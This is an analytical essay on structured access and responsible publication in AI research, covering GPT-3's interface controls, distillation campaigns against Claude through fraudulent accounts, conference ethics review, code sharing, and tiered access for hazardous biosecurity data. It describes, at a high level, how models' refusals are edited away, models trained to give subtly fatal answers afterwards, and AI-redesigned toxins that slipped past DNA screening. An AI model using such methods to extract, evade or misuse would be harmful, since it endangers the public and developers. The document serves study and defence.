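The other reason is that the developer can reverse each decision. OpenAI could not undo the release of a larger version of GPT-2, and it could predict the effects only from how people had used a weaker one. Through the interface, OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 itself, then tighten or relax the rules. But banning an established use would upset paying customers. A ban would also affect only future use, so OpenAI could cut off Porr's source of text but could not withdraw the articles he had already published.

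### Leahy's objection

Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate and kept his version private, thought these controls protected the wrong thing. He told Shevlane that GPT-3 had done 99.9% of its damage as soon as the paper came out. He compared GPT-3 to the nuclear bomb, whose only secret, according to an old saying, was that it was possible. Serious researchers, he said, had thought it silly to make models bigger until OpenAI showed them with GPT-3 that it worked.

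The damage he meant was faster progress towards AI that nobody knows how to control, whereas the interface was built to prevent things like spam and propaganda. Since the paper was already out, he wanted a version of GPT-3 with open weights so that researchers with little money could study how such models work and perhaps learn to make later ones safe.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker than the saying suggests. Los Alamos needed several thousand people to turn a known physical possibility into a weapon, as MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The idea behind GPT-3 was also public before May 2020. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in a widely read essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods using more computing power win in the long run. Nvidia and Microsoft had already trained language models much larger than GPT-2, and the GPT-3 paper strengthened the case for doing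 so.

Public attention also came later than Leahy's remark implies. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared, as early users of the interface posted examples of the model writing working software. China had the highest share of searches that year. The researchers had tried to avoid attention, but OpenAI's own product undid much of that effort. Specialists in other laboratories would have read the paper anyway, but withholding the weights did not prevent the model's abilities from becoming widely known.

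### Who built similar models, and how soon

The table follows Shevlane's account, which runs to February 2022.

| Date | Group | Model | Access to the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huawei, China | PanGu | None |
| Summer 2021 | Eleuther, a volunteer research group | 6 billion weights | Anyone could download it |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion weights | None |
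| December 2021 | DeepMind, Google's sister company | Gopher | None |
| By early 2022 | AI21, Israel, and Cohere, Canada | Models similar to GPT-3 | Paid interface |
| February 2022 | Eleuther | 20 billion weights | Anyone could download it |

Huawei's paper came 11 months after OpenAI's. Companies with enough money and chips needed only the published method, so withholding the weights did not stop them. This part of the record best supports Leahy, but it doesn't show how many of these projects the GPT-3 paper caused, because some of the companies were already building larger models.

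The weights mattered a great deal to everyone else. About two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody could download a model of its size, whereas comparable versions of GPT-2 had become public within months. Even Eleuther's model of February 2022 was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

Leahy, a leading member of Eleuther, explained the delay to Shevlane. GPT-2 fit on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which he could not have engineered alone. Five to ten good engineers could manage it, using software that Microsoft and Nvidia had made public. Hardware was the greater obstacle. Google again provided free computing, as it had for copies of GPT-2, but could not spare enough for a model of this size. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up.

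CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company moving into cloud computing, then offered to buy the chips if Eleuther would test them and work out what training such models required. A worldwide chip shortage delayed delivery. So Eleuther had the principle and could acquire the know-how, but it lacked the computing power that had been used to train GPT-3's weights.

Shevlane calls this protection a "compute moat". It holds as long as everyone who can build a comparable model also controls its use, so it does not require a monopoly. Several companies that built such models did control their use. AI21's rules closely resembled OpenAI's, and many mentions of AI21 in its terms of use mistakenly linked to OpenAI's charter. But one less cautious group could still undo the arrangement. An OpenAI employee had expected the moat to last "a year, at best", and by 2024 OpenAI was telling the United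 States government that the abilities of the most advanced models would eventually spread widely.

Leahy's percentage was a figure of speech that no measurement could confirm. Evidence up to 2022 suggests that publishing the principle did little to help people who wanted to misuse a model of GPT-3's size but could not afford to train one. It probably helped large companies compete. Leahy's main worry was this competition, which OpenAI could not influence through the interface.

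### Copying abilities through the interface

Even when a model's weights are private, customers can copy some of its abilities by distilling it through its interface. They send it many prompts that call for a particular ability, save the answers and use them to train another model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission can acquire some of the results of another company's research without seeing its weights or training recipe.

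A model's answers can be better training material than ordinary text because they can include the probabilities of several possible next words, while text shows only the word that came next. GPT-3's interface showed five likely tokens by default, and users had to apply to see more. Shevlane thinks OpenAI probably set this limit to prevent copying. OpenAI also capped each customer's usage. One employee believed that only the largest customers could extract enough to matter, and that they would have to deceive the company on a large scale to do it.

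In February 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others had it grade answers against a set of criteria. Both are forms of know-how that a laboratory would otherwise have to produce itself or pay people to write down.

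The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit on each account would have achieved little. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and repetitive prompts. The accounts came through resellers, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Withdrawing access is much less effective against someone with thousands of false identities than against a business that has built a product on one account.

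These remain one company's allegations about its competitors. Anthropic said it used internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies to link the accounts to the companies with high confidence. Its post did not include the underlying records. When TechInformed reported the claims, none of the three companies had responded publicly or to journalists' requests for comment.

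Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure how much the companies gained. Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 5% of the text used to train GPT-3. This is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but plenty to fine-tune one. A distiller would then still need a capable model of its own and the computing power to improve it, and Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

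By 2026 structured access involved checking identities and sharing intelligence as well as reviewing applications. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, citing national security, and it was exchanging technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which honest researchers also use, because it said people had exploited these routes most often.

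### Power over what academics can study

Academics had complained since GPT-3 about depending on a company's permission. When the interface opened, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applications for its academic programme but admitted very few researchers, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. The company thus influenced which questions outsiders could investigate first. A researcher told Shevlane about a student who had to ration her experiments each month to stay within a quota. One academic group with free access briefly became OpenAI's third-largest user, and staff had to talk to the group about the cost.

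Researchers could still learn a lot through the interface. They tested GPT-3 on school mathematics, measured how truthful its answers were, and found that it repeated prejudices against Muslims. Users also got better code out of it than OpenAI's staff had.

Other work was impossible because outsiders could not inspect the weights or the activity inside the model, change individual parts, search the training data or compare versions from different stages of training. Leahy's group had found, in its own models, that the second-to-last layer held more information about the meaning of a text than the last. Nobody could check this in GPT-3 through the interface, which showed only the model's final output. Without the training data, researchers also struggled to tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the internet.

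Shevlane thinks better interfaces could remove some of these limits. A researcher could send an analysis program to the company, which would run it on the model and return the results. An independent organization could host models for many laboratories and decide who may use them. Governments could also require companies to give researchers a minimum level of access.

He also disputes that releasing weights distributes power. Anyone who downloads a model can use it but gains no say over how others use it. And many AI systems mainly strengthen people who already have authority. Workplace surveillance software, for example, is of little use to the employees it monitors. When a model is kept behind an interface, a regulator can instruct the company that runs it, and forbidden uses can be blocked at the interface.

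That argument depends on a regulator using the opportunity. When Shevlane was writing, OpenAI alone decided what users could do with GPT-3 and how deeply scientists could examine it. The company also had the best information about the model's effects, because it reviewed the applications and monitored the traffic. It advertised some of those applications but published no general account of what people were using GPT-3 for, so social scientists mostly had to study what the model might do.

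## Machine-learning conferences: ethics review and the sharing of code and weights

OpenAI set the rules for GPT-3 on its own, but most machine-learning researchers publish through conferences. They submit short papers, other researchers review them for scientific merit, and the organizers post the accepted ones online. Conferences ask authors to share enough for others to reproduce their results, but also not to release things that people are likely to misuse, and these demands can conflict. In an example from Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because the conference requires all data to be public.

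### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most prestigious meetings, introduced a requirement that authors add a broader impact statement about the possible good and bad effects of their work. It also introduced ethics review, in which specialists examined papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged and advised on whether to accept them.

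One of the organizers told Shevlane that the measures were a response to a few 2019 conference papers that people had criticized on Twitter after publication. One paper described a program that generated a picture of a speaker's face from a recording of their voice. Another included a method for altering photographs of politicians to make them look more left-wing or right-wing. The impact statements followed a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who thought it was irresponsible for papers to mention only the benefits of research to society.

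About 90% of the 2020 papers included a statement, and the statements averaged seven sentences. Many authors disliked the requirement. One replied to a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said it had made them think. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers, and the organizers rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year.

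In 2021 new organizers stopped requiring a separate statement and expanded the ethics review. Instead of the statement, they gave authors an extra page and a checklist that covered whether they had discussed negative effects such as disinformation, surveillance or unfairness. The organizers recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who could now examine any flagged paper, regardless of its chances of acceptance. But they described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight others after the authors had made changes.

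Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and found that the reviewers focused mostly on what authors wrote about risk. One paper presented a way to identify people from how they play chess, and implied that the method would work on other behaviour, such as writing. The organizers asked for more discussion of the ethics. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such identification in a harmless setting before somebody develops it for a riskier one, and the organizers accepted the paper.

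Another paper described a way to steer the text that language models produce. An ethics reviewer complained that the authors had not acknowledged that reducing the risks of such systems is "an extremely complex socio-technical problem". The authors copied the phrase into their paper, which the conference then accepted. OpenAI had asked how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the authors had written about misuse carefully enough. Shevlane concedes that this kind of review might gradually change how researchers think, but he did not try to measure that effect.

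The rules on code are also mild. According to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, which reviewers are "welcome" but "not required" to read. ICLR and the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV do the same. ICML tells authors that decisions will take into account whether code is easily available, but lets reviewers decide whether to look at supplementary material. Reviewers at all five conferences can therefore recommend a paper without opening its code to check that it works or to consider what else it could do.

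### Why ethics review rarely covers code and weights

Shevlane attributes this pattern to the system the organizers were building on, in which conferences review papers one at a time. The social effects of a technology usually come from many papers together. Most NeurIPS papers improve general methods, and the organizers classed fewer than 20% of the 2019 papers as applications. His clearest example is backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a model should change during training. Its inventors published it in 1986, but an ethics reviewer then would have had little to say about it, because its importance became clear only after researchers had combined it with other techniques and far more computing power.

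The 2020 organizers recognized the difficulty and let researchers whose work was very theoretical or general state that an impact statement did not apply. Shevlane objects that such work makes up a large part of the conference, probably including the papers that will turn out to matter most. He thinks it would be better for large groups of researchers to discuss the field's effects in workshops than for more authors to write statements, although he expects that mainly people already interested in ethics would attend.

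Reviewing papers separately can also discourage authors from raising larger concerns. A paper submitted to ICLR in 2022 contained a passage saying that the work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, which might escape human control. A reviewer asked the authors to address the implications of the paper more specifically. They deleted the passage and wrote that they could not foresee any negative effect.

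Another obstacle is that authors want their papers accepted, so they have a reason to avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute. A researcher who works on training algorithms told Shevlane that people in his area would write that faster training might reduce carbon emissions. He thought they had seen the point on social media and assumed that reviewers expected it, without weighing the costs and benefits.

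Shevlane also criticizes the choice between accepting and rejecting a paper as a blunt tool, and notes that the conferences still treat research as separate from its applications. The choice is especially blunt for trained models, because a reviewer may want the paper published but not the weights, and can't separate the two by accepting or rejecting the paper. The decision may also come too late, since authors often post their papers publicly while the conference is still reviewing them, and nothing stops them from posting the model as well. Rejection then denies them a conference publication but doesn't remove the files from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

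In 1939, Leo Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University agreed to send new papers on nuclear fission to the *Physical Review*, which would record when it received them and publish them later. Researchers could then prove that they had been first without making their results public. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. Shevlane points out that AI conferences have not moved in this direction, even though their power to decline papers might suggest it. Partnership on AI says that researchers who worry about misuse may lose credit for a discovery because they cannot register it without publishing it in full.

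### What researchers think they must share

A conference that treated the weights separately from the paper would have had some support from researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the respondents, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model.

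The 22% figure comes from a question about what researchers must do in every case. Most respondents supported sharing all aspects of research, so the figure does not mean that everyone else wanted to keep models private. But 59% favoured review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact", so most accepted, at least in principle, something like the ethics review that NeurIPS introduced the following year.

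The survey took place in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. Of the 3,030 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions. People with strong opinions about AI policy may have been more likely to reply, and the spread of much more capable models may have changed opinions since.

Partnership on AI consulted people across the field and published a white paper with six recommendations on responsible publication. It addressed them to individual researchers, the leaders of research organizations, and conferences and journals, since none of these groups can change the customs alone. Its accompanying guidance lists several choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

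- A team can publish an insight and keep the trained model, or release a useful model without fully describing how it trained it.
- It can wait until a safeguard is ready, until a date it has announced, or until another group is about to publish something similar.
- It can give material to selected academics or collaborators, or to people who ask for access and explain what they want it for.

Partnership on AI expects these measures to make misuse less convenient and give others time to prepare, but not to prevent it permanently. It also explains why AI researchers cannot simply copy the computer security practice of warning whoever can fix a flaw before announcing it. Someone who finds a bug in Microsoft's software can tell Microsoft, but a researcher who finds a way to make convincing fake videos has nobody to tell, because the weakness is in human eyesight. One suggestion is a pool of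 security specialists, social scientists and other experts who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements.

The guidance warns that a company could adopt a very restrictive policy, call it responsible publication and use it to protect its intellectual property. A conference that allowed more exceptions would therefore need to know why authors had withheld a model.

### How much authors share now

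Code sharing has increased since the mid-2010s. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share mentioning a link to the code rose from 13% to 69%. The share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

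They then estimated how many of the results other people could reproduce. An earlier team had succeeded with six of seven papers that shared code and data, or 86%, and with five of 15 that shared only data, or 33%. In 2024 the two groups made up 64% and 27% of papers, which gives:

(0.64 × 0.86) + (0.27 × 0.33) ≈ 0.64.

The estimate for 2014 was 28%. The direction is plausible, but the calculation uses only 22 attempted reproductions and assumes that the same success rates apply to every conference and year.

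Conference rules do not seem to have caused the improvement. NeurIPS adopted a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and three of the other conferences followed. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven kinds of documentation before and after each conference changed its requirements. Improvement sped up in 15 of 35 cases, which is no more than would be expected by chance. The exception was hardware, which authors described more often after the checklists were introduced, particularly at NeurIPS.

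Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at a partly different set of conferences and tried to open each link. Their program picked the address most likely to contain a paper's code, copied the files and used a language model to assess them. The table gives percentages of accepted papers, calculated from their counts for 2024 and 2025. ICCV meets every other year, so its earlier figure is for 2023.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Weights |
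|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% → 44% | 43% → 39% | 29% → 26% |
| ICCV | 48% → 41% | 46% → 35% | 30% → 25% |
| ICLR | 52% → 51% | 49% → 45% | 22% → 22% |
| ICML | 44% → 44% | 40% → 39% | 16% → 16% |
| NeurIPS | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% | 21% → 17% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences in 2025, but the share with code of either kind barely changed at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. At NeurIPS, the share with weights fell by more than the share with code of either kind. These counts only partly support their claim that code sharing fell markedly at all five conferences and that weight sharing fell less.

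The NeurIPS figures are also less certain than the others. In 2025 the program failed to copy 41% of the links it had picked out, up from 25% the year before. Most failures came from broken links, but sometimes the program had picked a link to something other than the paper's code. The one-year fall may therefore be partly a result of the counting method.

These percentages are lower than Coakley and colleagues' 69% because a link in a paper doesn't guarantee that the code is available. Some links lead to an empty page that has said "code coming soon" for more than a year. Authors have an incentive to release their code, since papers with code receive more than twice as many citations on average, although better or more practical papers may also be more likely to come with code.

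The fall in shared training code matters because readers can use test code and weights to check a model's score, but not how the researchers achieved it. For example, they can't check whether the model was trained on the test questions. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe releasing test code and weights without training code as the usual compromise for companies that want to keep their methods from competitors.

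Code also does not replace the people who wrote it. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is consistent with some of the know-how having stayed with the authors.

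At each of the five conferences, fewer than a third of papers came with weights, partly because many papers do not produce a model that anyone would want to reuse. Satellite-image research is a better test of sharing, because researchers there train models for others to adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on such models from 2019 to 2025 and found that 39% released no weights. This includes the 19% of all papers that released code but no weights, so a reader would have to repeat the training to get the model.

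Researchers who lack a rival model's weights cannot run it themselves, so they often copy its score from another paper. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on what appeared to be the same test. In 47 of them, the scores differed by five percentage points or more. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Missing weights are only one possible cause of these differences, since researchers also leave out details of how they ran their tests.

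Corley and colleagues want authors to release weights under a named licence by the time of publication, or explain what prevents it. Such explanations would be useful in riskier fields too, because a reader who finds no weights usually cannot tell whether the authors feared misuse, had a commercial reason or never got round to uploading them.

### Graded disclosure in safety research

Safety researchers need other people to check their claims, but some of their material would help attackers. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie was the only assessor, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as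 high as about 28%, but the checks are evidently not routine.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and compares the approach to that of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. The last column of the table follows from what researchers would release at each level.

| Level | What researchers release | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
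| L0: public | Code, test procedure, overall results, a summary of known uncertainties, and data where the law allows | Anyone can look for errors and repeat the tests, given the model or the means to train it |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks | Anyone can examine the method and the remaining material, but not results that depend on what is missing |
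| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | The vetted people can repeat the work, and everyone else must rely on their report |
| L3: delayed release | At first, only a notice that a restriction exists and the reason for it | Nobody outside can check the result until the release, but anyone can see that the researchers owe one |

L2 is the most useful level for checking a hazardous result, but how useful it is depends on who does the vetting. If the developer can block an outsider's findings, as OpenAI could with its GPT-2 partners, those findings are weaker evidence than findings from someone who is free to report a failure.

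Navaie therefore adds a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee of at least three people would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. They would then sign a public log entry. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a new committee would review it. At least half of the new members would be people who had no part in the first decision.

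Navaie intends the levels to protect commercial secrets as well as prevent misuse, but the committee's form covers only misuse. A company could therefore describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure, which is the abuse that Partnership on AI warned about. The signed log and the right of appeal would make this harder if the outsiders understood the material well enough to object. Navaie's proposal is still untested as rules for a conference or laboratory.

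*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a case where checking and safety conflict sharply. Anyone who downloads a language model's weights can edit them so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Russinovich trained models to behave normally until someone makes such an edit, and then to give fluent answers containing a critical error. In the seven models that met his criteria, between 51% and 90% of answers to hazardous requests had a flaw rated fatal in the evaluation.

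To confirm those percentages, an outsider would need the edited models' answers about chemical and biological hazards, and some of those answers are correct. Russinovich printed redacted examples side by side, much as L1 would allow. Readers can see that a false answer resembles a real one, but they cannot confirm that the error would make the procedure fail. The defence also requires the developer to keep the original model private, because an attacker who had it could ignore the treated version. Russinovich experimented on public models as stand-ins, so other researchers can at least start from the same ones. For a new model, a sceptic could compare the two versions only if the developer released the original, which would defeat the defence.

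Researchers in this position could publish their test code and withhold the trained models. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the scoring and run the same tests on their own models, but they could not confirm the withheld models' scores. As a partial remedy for papers in general, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that authors submit a model's saved outputs so that a reviewer can recalculate the scores. In a trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short scoring program and up to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch arithmetic errors, but authors could still forge the outputs. If a model answers questions about weapons, its outputs are themselves sensitive, so only vetted reviewers could do even this check.

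## MegaSyn and the Paraphrase Project: findings published, tools restricted

Researchers at two companies have used AI to design toxic substances on a computer, as a warning, and published only part of their work. In 2022 a team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described what its software could do but kept the new molecules private. In October 2025 a group led by Microsoft published a study in *Science* and placed the sensitive data and code with a non-profit that shares them only with approved researchers. This is close to the controlled access that Navaie later proposed for AI safety research.

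### MegaSyn

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses a program called MegaSyn to look for medicines. The program proposes molecules, and trained models predict how each one would act in the body. Normally the program favours molecules that should work against a disease and penalises those likely to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the company's researchers set the program to favour toxic molecules instead.

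*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that MegaSyn proposed some 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in under six hours. Among them were the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. The training data had not included nerve agents, so their appearance suggests that the search was finding real poisons. The models also predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than the known weapons.

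Urbina and colleagues published the principle that software for finding safe drugs can also find poisons, and they reported how little time the search took. They did not publish the new molecules or the working set-up, because either would have let a malicious reader skip repeating the search. They admitted that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

MegaSyn was already private because it is a commercial product. Keeping it private offered limited protection, since similar software and toxicity data were publicly available and people trained in chemistry and machine learning could build a substitute. Withholding the list mainly hindered people without that training, who would also have been the least able to make anything on it. Urbina and colleagues recommended that other developers of such models provide access through an interface with access controls,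 citing OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 as an example.

The main objection was that proposing a molecule is much easier than making one. A chemist would need a series of reactions that produces it, ingredients that governments may control, and the skill to handle something lethal. The molecule might also be unstable, or it might be harmless, since toxicity predictions are estimates and are least reliable for structures unlike those in the training data. Urbina and colleagues had not made any of the molecules or checked whether anyone could. They argued that the need to synthesize the molecules was less reassuring than it sounded, because many companies make chemicals to order and governments regulate them poorly.

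The objection is a good one for this experiment. MegaSyn's models held some of the know-how for designing drugs but none for manufacturing them, so an attacker with the full list would still have had most of the work to do. Anyone able to do that work already knows about the established nerve agents. But without the molecules or the program, readers could not judge how many of the 40,000 were chemically plausible and had to take the central result on trust.

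### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

The Microsoft study concerned proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The sequence of amino acids determines the shape a protein folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A scientist who has designed a protein on a computer usually has a specialist company make the DNA that encodes it. These companies check who the customer is and compare the requested DNA with known hazardous sequences. More than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries develop such checks together through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

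In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether open-source design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but passed DNA companies' screening. The two generated thousands of altered versions of one well-known toxin, entirely on a computer, and asked DNA companies to test them. Virtually all passed, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. A White House biosecurity official who had read a draft told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it.

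The researchers followed computer security practice and kept the flaw confidential until a fix was in place. Unlike many AI researchers, they had somebody to warn, because the DNA companies shared an association and could change their software. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening programs had a first fix within a week or two.

To find out whether the fix worked for more than one toxin, the team extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and 10 viral proteins. They generated hundreds or thousands of versions of each. They then used other software to predict each version's shape, compared that shape with the original, and considered the prediction's confidence score. They were most concerned with versions that scored well on both measures, because those were the most likely to still work.

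Before the fixes, results varied by screening program, and some programs flagged barely any of these versions. After the fixes, the programs flagged 97% of them on average, the team reported in a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The consortium's members had learned of the problem and the fixes that July, about five months before the public did.

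The 97% is an average over several programs and covers only the versions the predictions singled out. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but said that turning a generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might be impossible to produce in quantity. The same objection applied to MegaSyn, but the Microsoft team's main claim was about screening software, which the team could test without making any proteins.

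The fix may not last, either. The altered proteins were all variations on known ones, but newer tools are getting better at designing proteins unlike any in nature. James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, pointed out that the study's tools were already two years old when it was published. He wanted someone to repeat the test every six months.

### Deciding what to publish

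The team spent much longer deciding what to say about the flaw than finding and fixing it. Wittmann said they wrote their first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include in the published version.

The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some thought nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered virus could kill so many people, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. For each item, the researchers tried to say what someone might do with it and whether publishing it would add to what people could already do. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said this test of marginal risk had allowed them to publish more than they otherwise would have.

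*Science* rejected the first version of the Paraphrase Project paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, The Tech reported. Horvitz gave a milder account, saying that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details, which the authors had withheld with an explanation. In both accounts, the journal would not accept a warning that readers had to take on trust, as they had to with MegaSyn.

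The authors then proposed that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization where Alexanian is the technical lead, hold the sensitive material. *Science* agreed, and in October 2025 it published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can read the article and its supplement, which include much that the preprint left out, but only approved applicants can get the restricted data and code.

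In *When AI Meets Biology*, a Microsoft blog post, Horvitz writes that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. *Science* had faced a similar choice over the H5N1 bird flu research. In 2011 the American advisory board wanted the journals to leave out the methods, with the details going only to people who needed them. Nobody had a working system for that, and in 2012, after the board had changed its advice, *Science* published its paper in full.

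### How the tiered access scheme works

Tiered access means sorting research materials by hazard and giving the more hazardous ones only to vetted applicants. Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. The least sensitive is the collection of redesigned protein sequences, which would save someone the work of generating them. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening programs flagged, which she thought would make an attacker's life "quite a bit easier". The most sensitive is the code for the whole process. It would save a malicious person the trouble of combining the tools themselves, though they could still do so because the tools are open-source.

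Someone who wants any of this material goes through the following steps:

1. The applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
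4. IBBIS provides the data or code. If it turns an applicant down, it lists its reasons and invites them to reply.

IBBIS modelled the vetting on the checks that DNA companies already make on their customers. Alexanian said that the vetting looks for reasons to exclude people rather than reasons to admit them, and that most applicants should succeed. Applicants without a recognizable institution can explain why they don't have one, whereas a strict affiliation rule would exclude independent researchers.

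Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. Microsoft took the idea from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university. IBBIS can make material public once it is no longer dangerous. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization is to take over.

### Who decides, and for how long

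The authors drew up the tiers, the editors of *Science* judged the result a proper scientific paper, and IBBIS decides who sees the rest. This arrangement divides the decisions among more parties than OpenAI's release of GPT-2 did.

The separation is incomplete, though. Alexanian works for IBBIS and co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. A scientist who suspects that the study is wrong must ask an author's employer for the evidence. IBBIS has a reason to be fair to critics, since it wants other researchers to trust the scheme, and having to give written reasons makes it harder to reject someone for a bad reason. But a rejected applicant can only appeal to IBBIS. A second committee, as in Navaie's proposal, would be a simple improvement.

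The scheme also depends entirely on voluntary agreement. No law required the Microsoft team to restrict its data, and another group could repeat the work with open-source tools and publish everything. Wittmann and colleagues reduced the harm this could do by waiting to publish until the screening companies had fixed their software. An attacker who rebuilt the process today would face better screening, at least from companies that had installed the fixes.

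Keeping the restrictions up to date will probably be harder for the scheme than staying funded. Microsoft's announcement gives no figure for the endowment, and assessing applications takes specialists' time, but few people want to test screening software, so there should be few applications. If design tools improve as quickly as Diggans expects, the 2023 sequences will soon be of little use to attackers or defenders, and IBBIS should then release them. A custodian has little incentive to do so, because it would be blamed for any misuse and get little credit for openness. A fixed date for reviewing each tier would help.

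The authors hoped that others would copy the arrangement. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other people with hazardous data about something similar. A year later, no other authors or journal appear to have announced a paper that uses the arrangement, possibly because few researchers have such findings and those who do may choose not to publish. Setting up the first case also took a lot of work, though the next group could follow the existing procedure.

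Related ideas have spread faster for biological AI tools than for the data behind papers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends basing access on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. One of its examples is software that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads, which could help people design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that might be used to train such tools.

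CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its own pandemic research platform and intends to use the same tiers for clinical records, licensed data and proprietary designs. A single set of tiers is easier to run, but an outsider who is refused access may not know whether the reason was biosecurity, privacy or commercial interests. The IBBIS scheme avoids that confusion because it covers only material that the authors considered hazardous.

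### Would it work for model weights?

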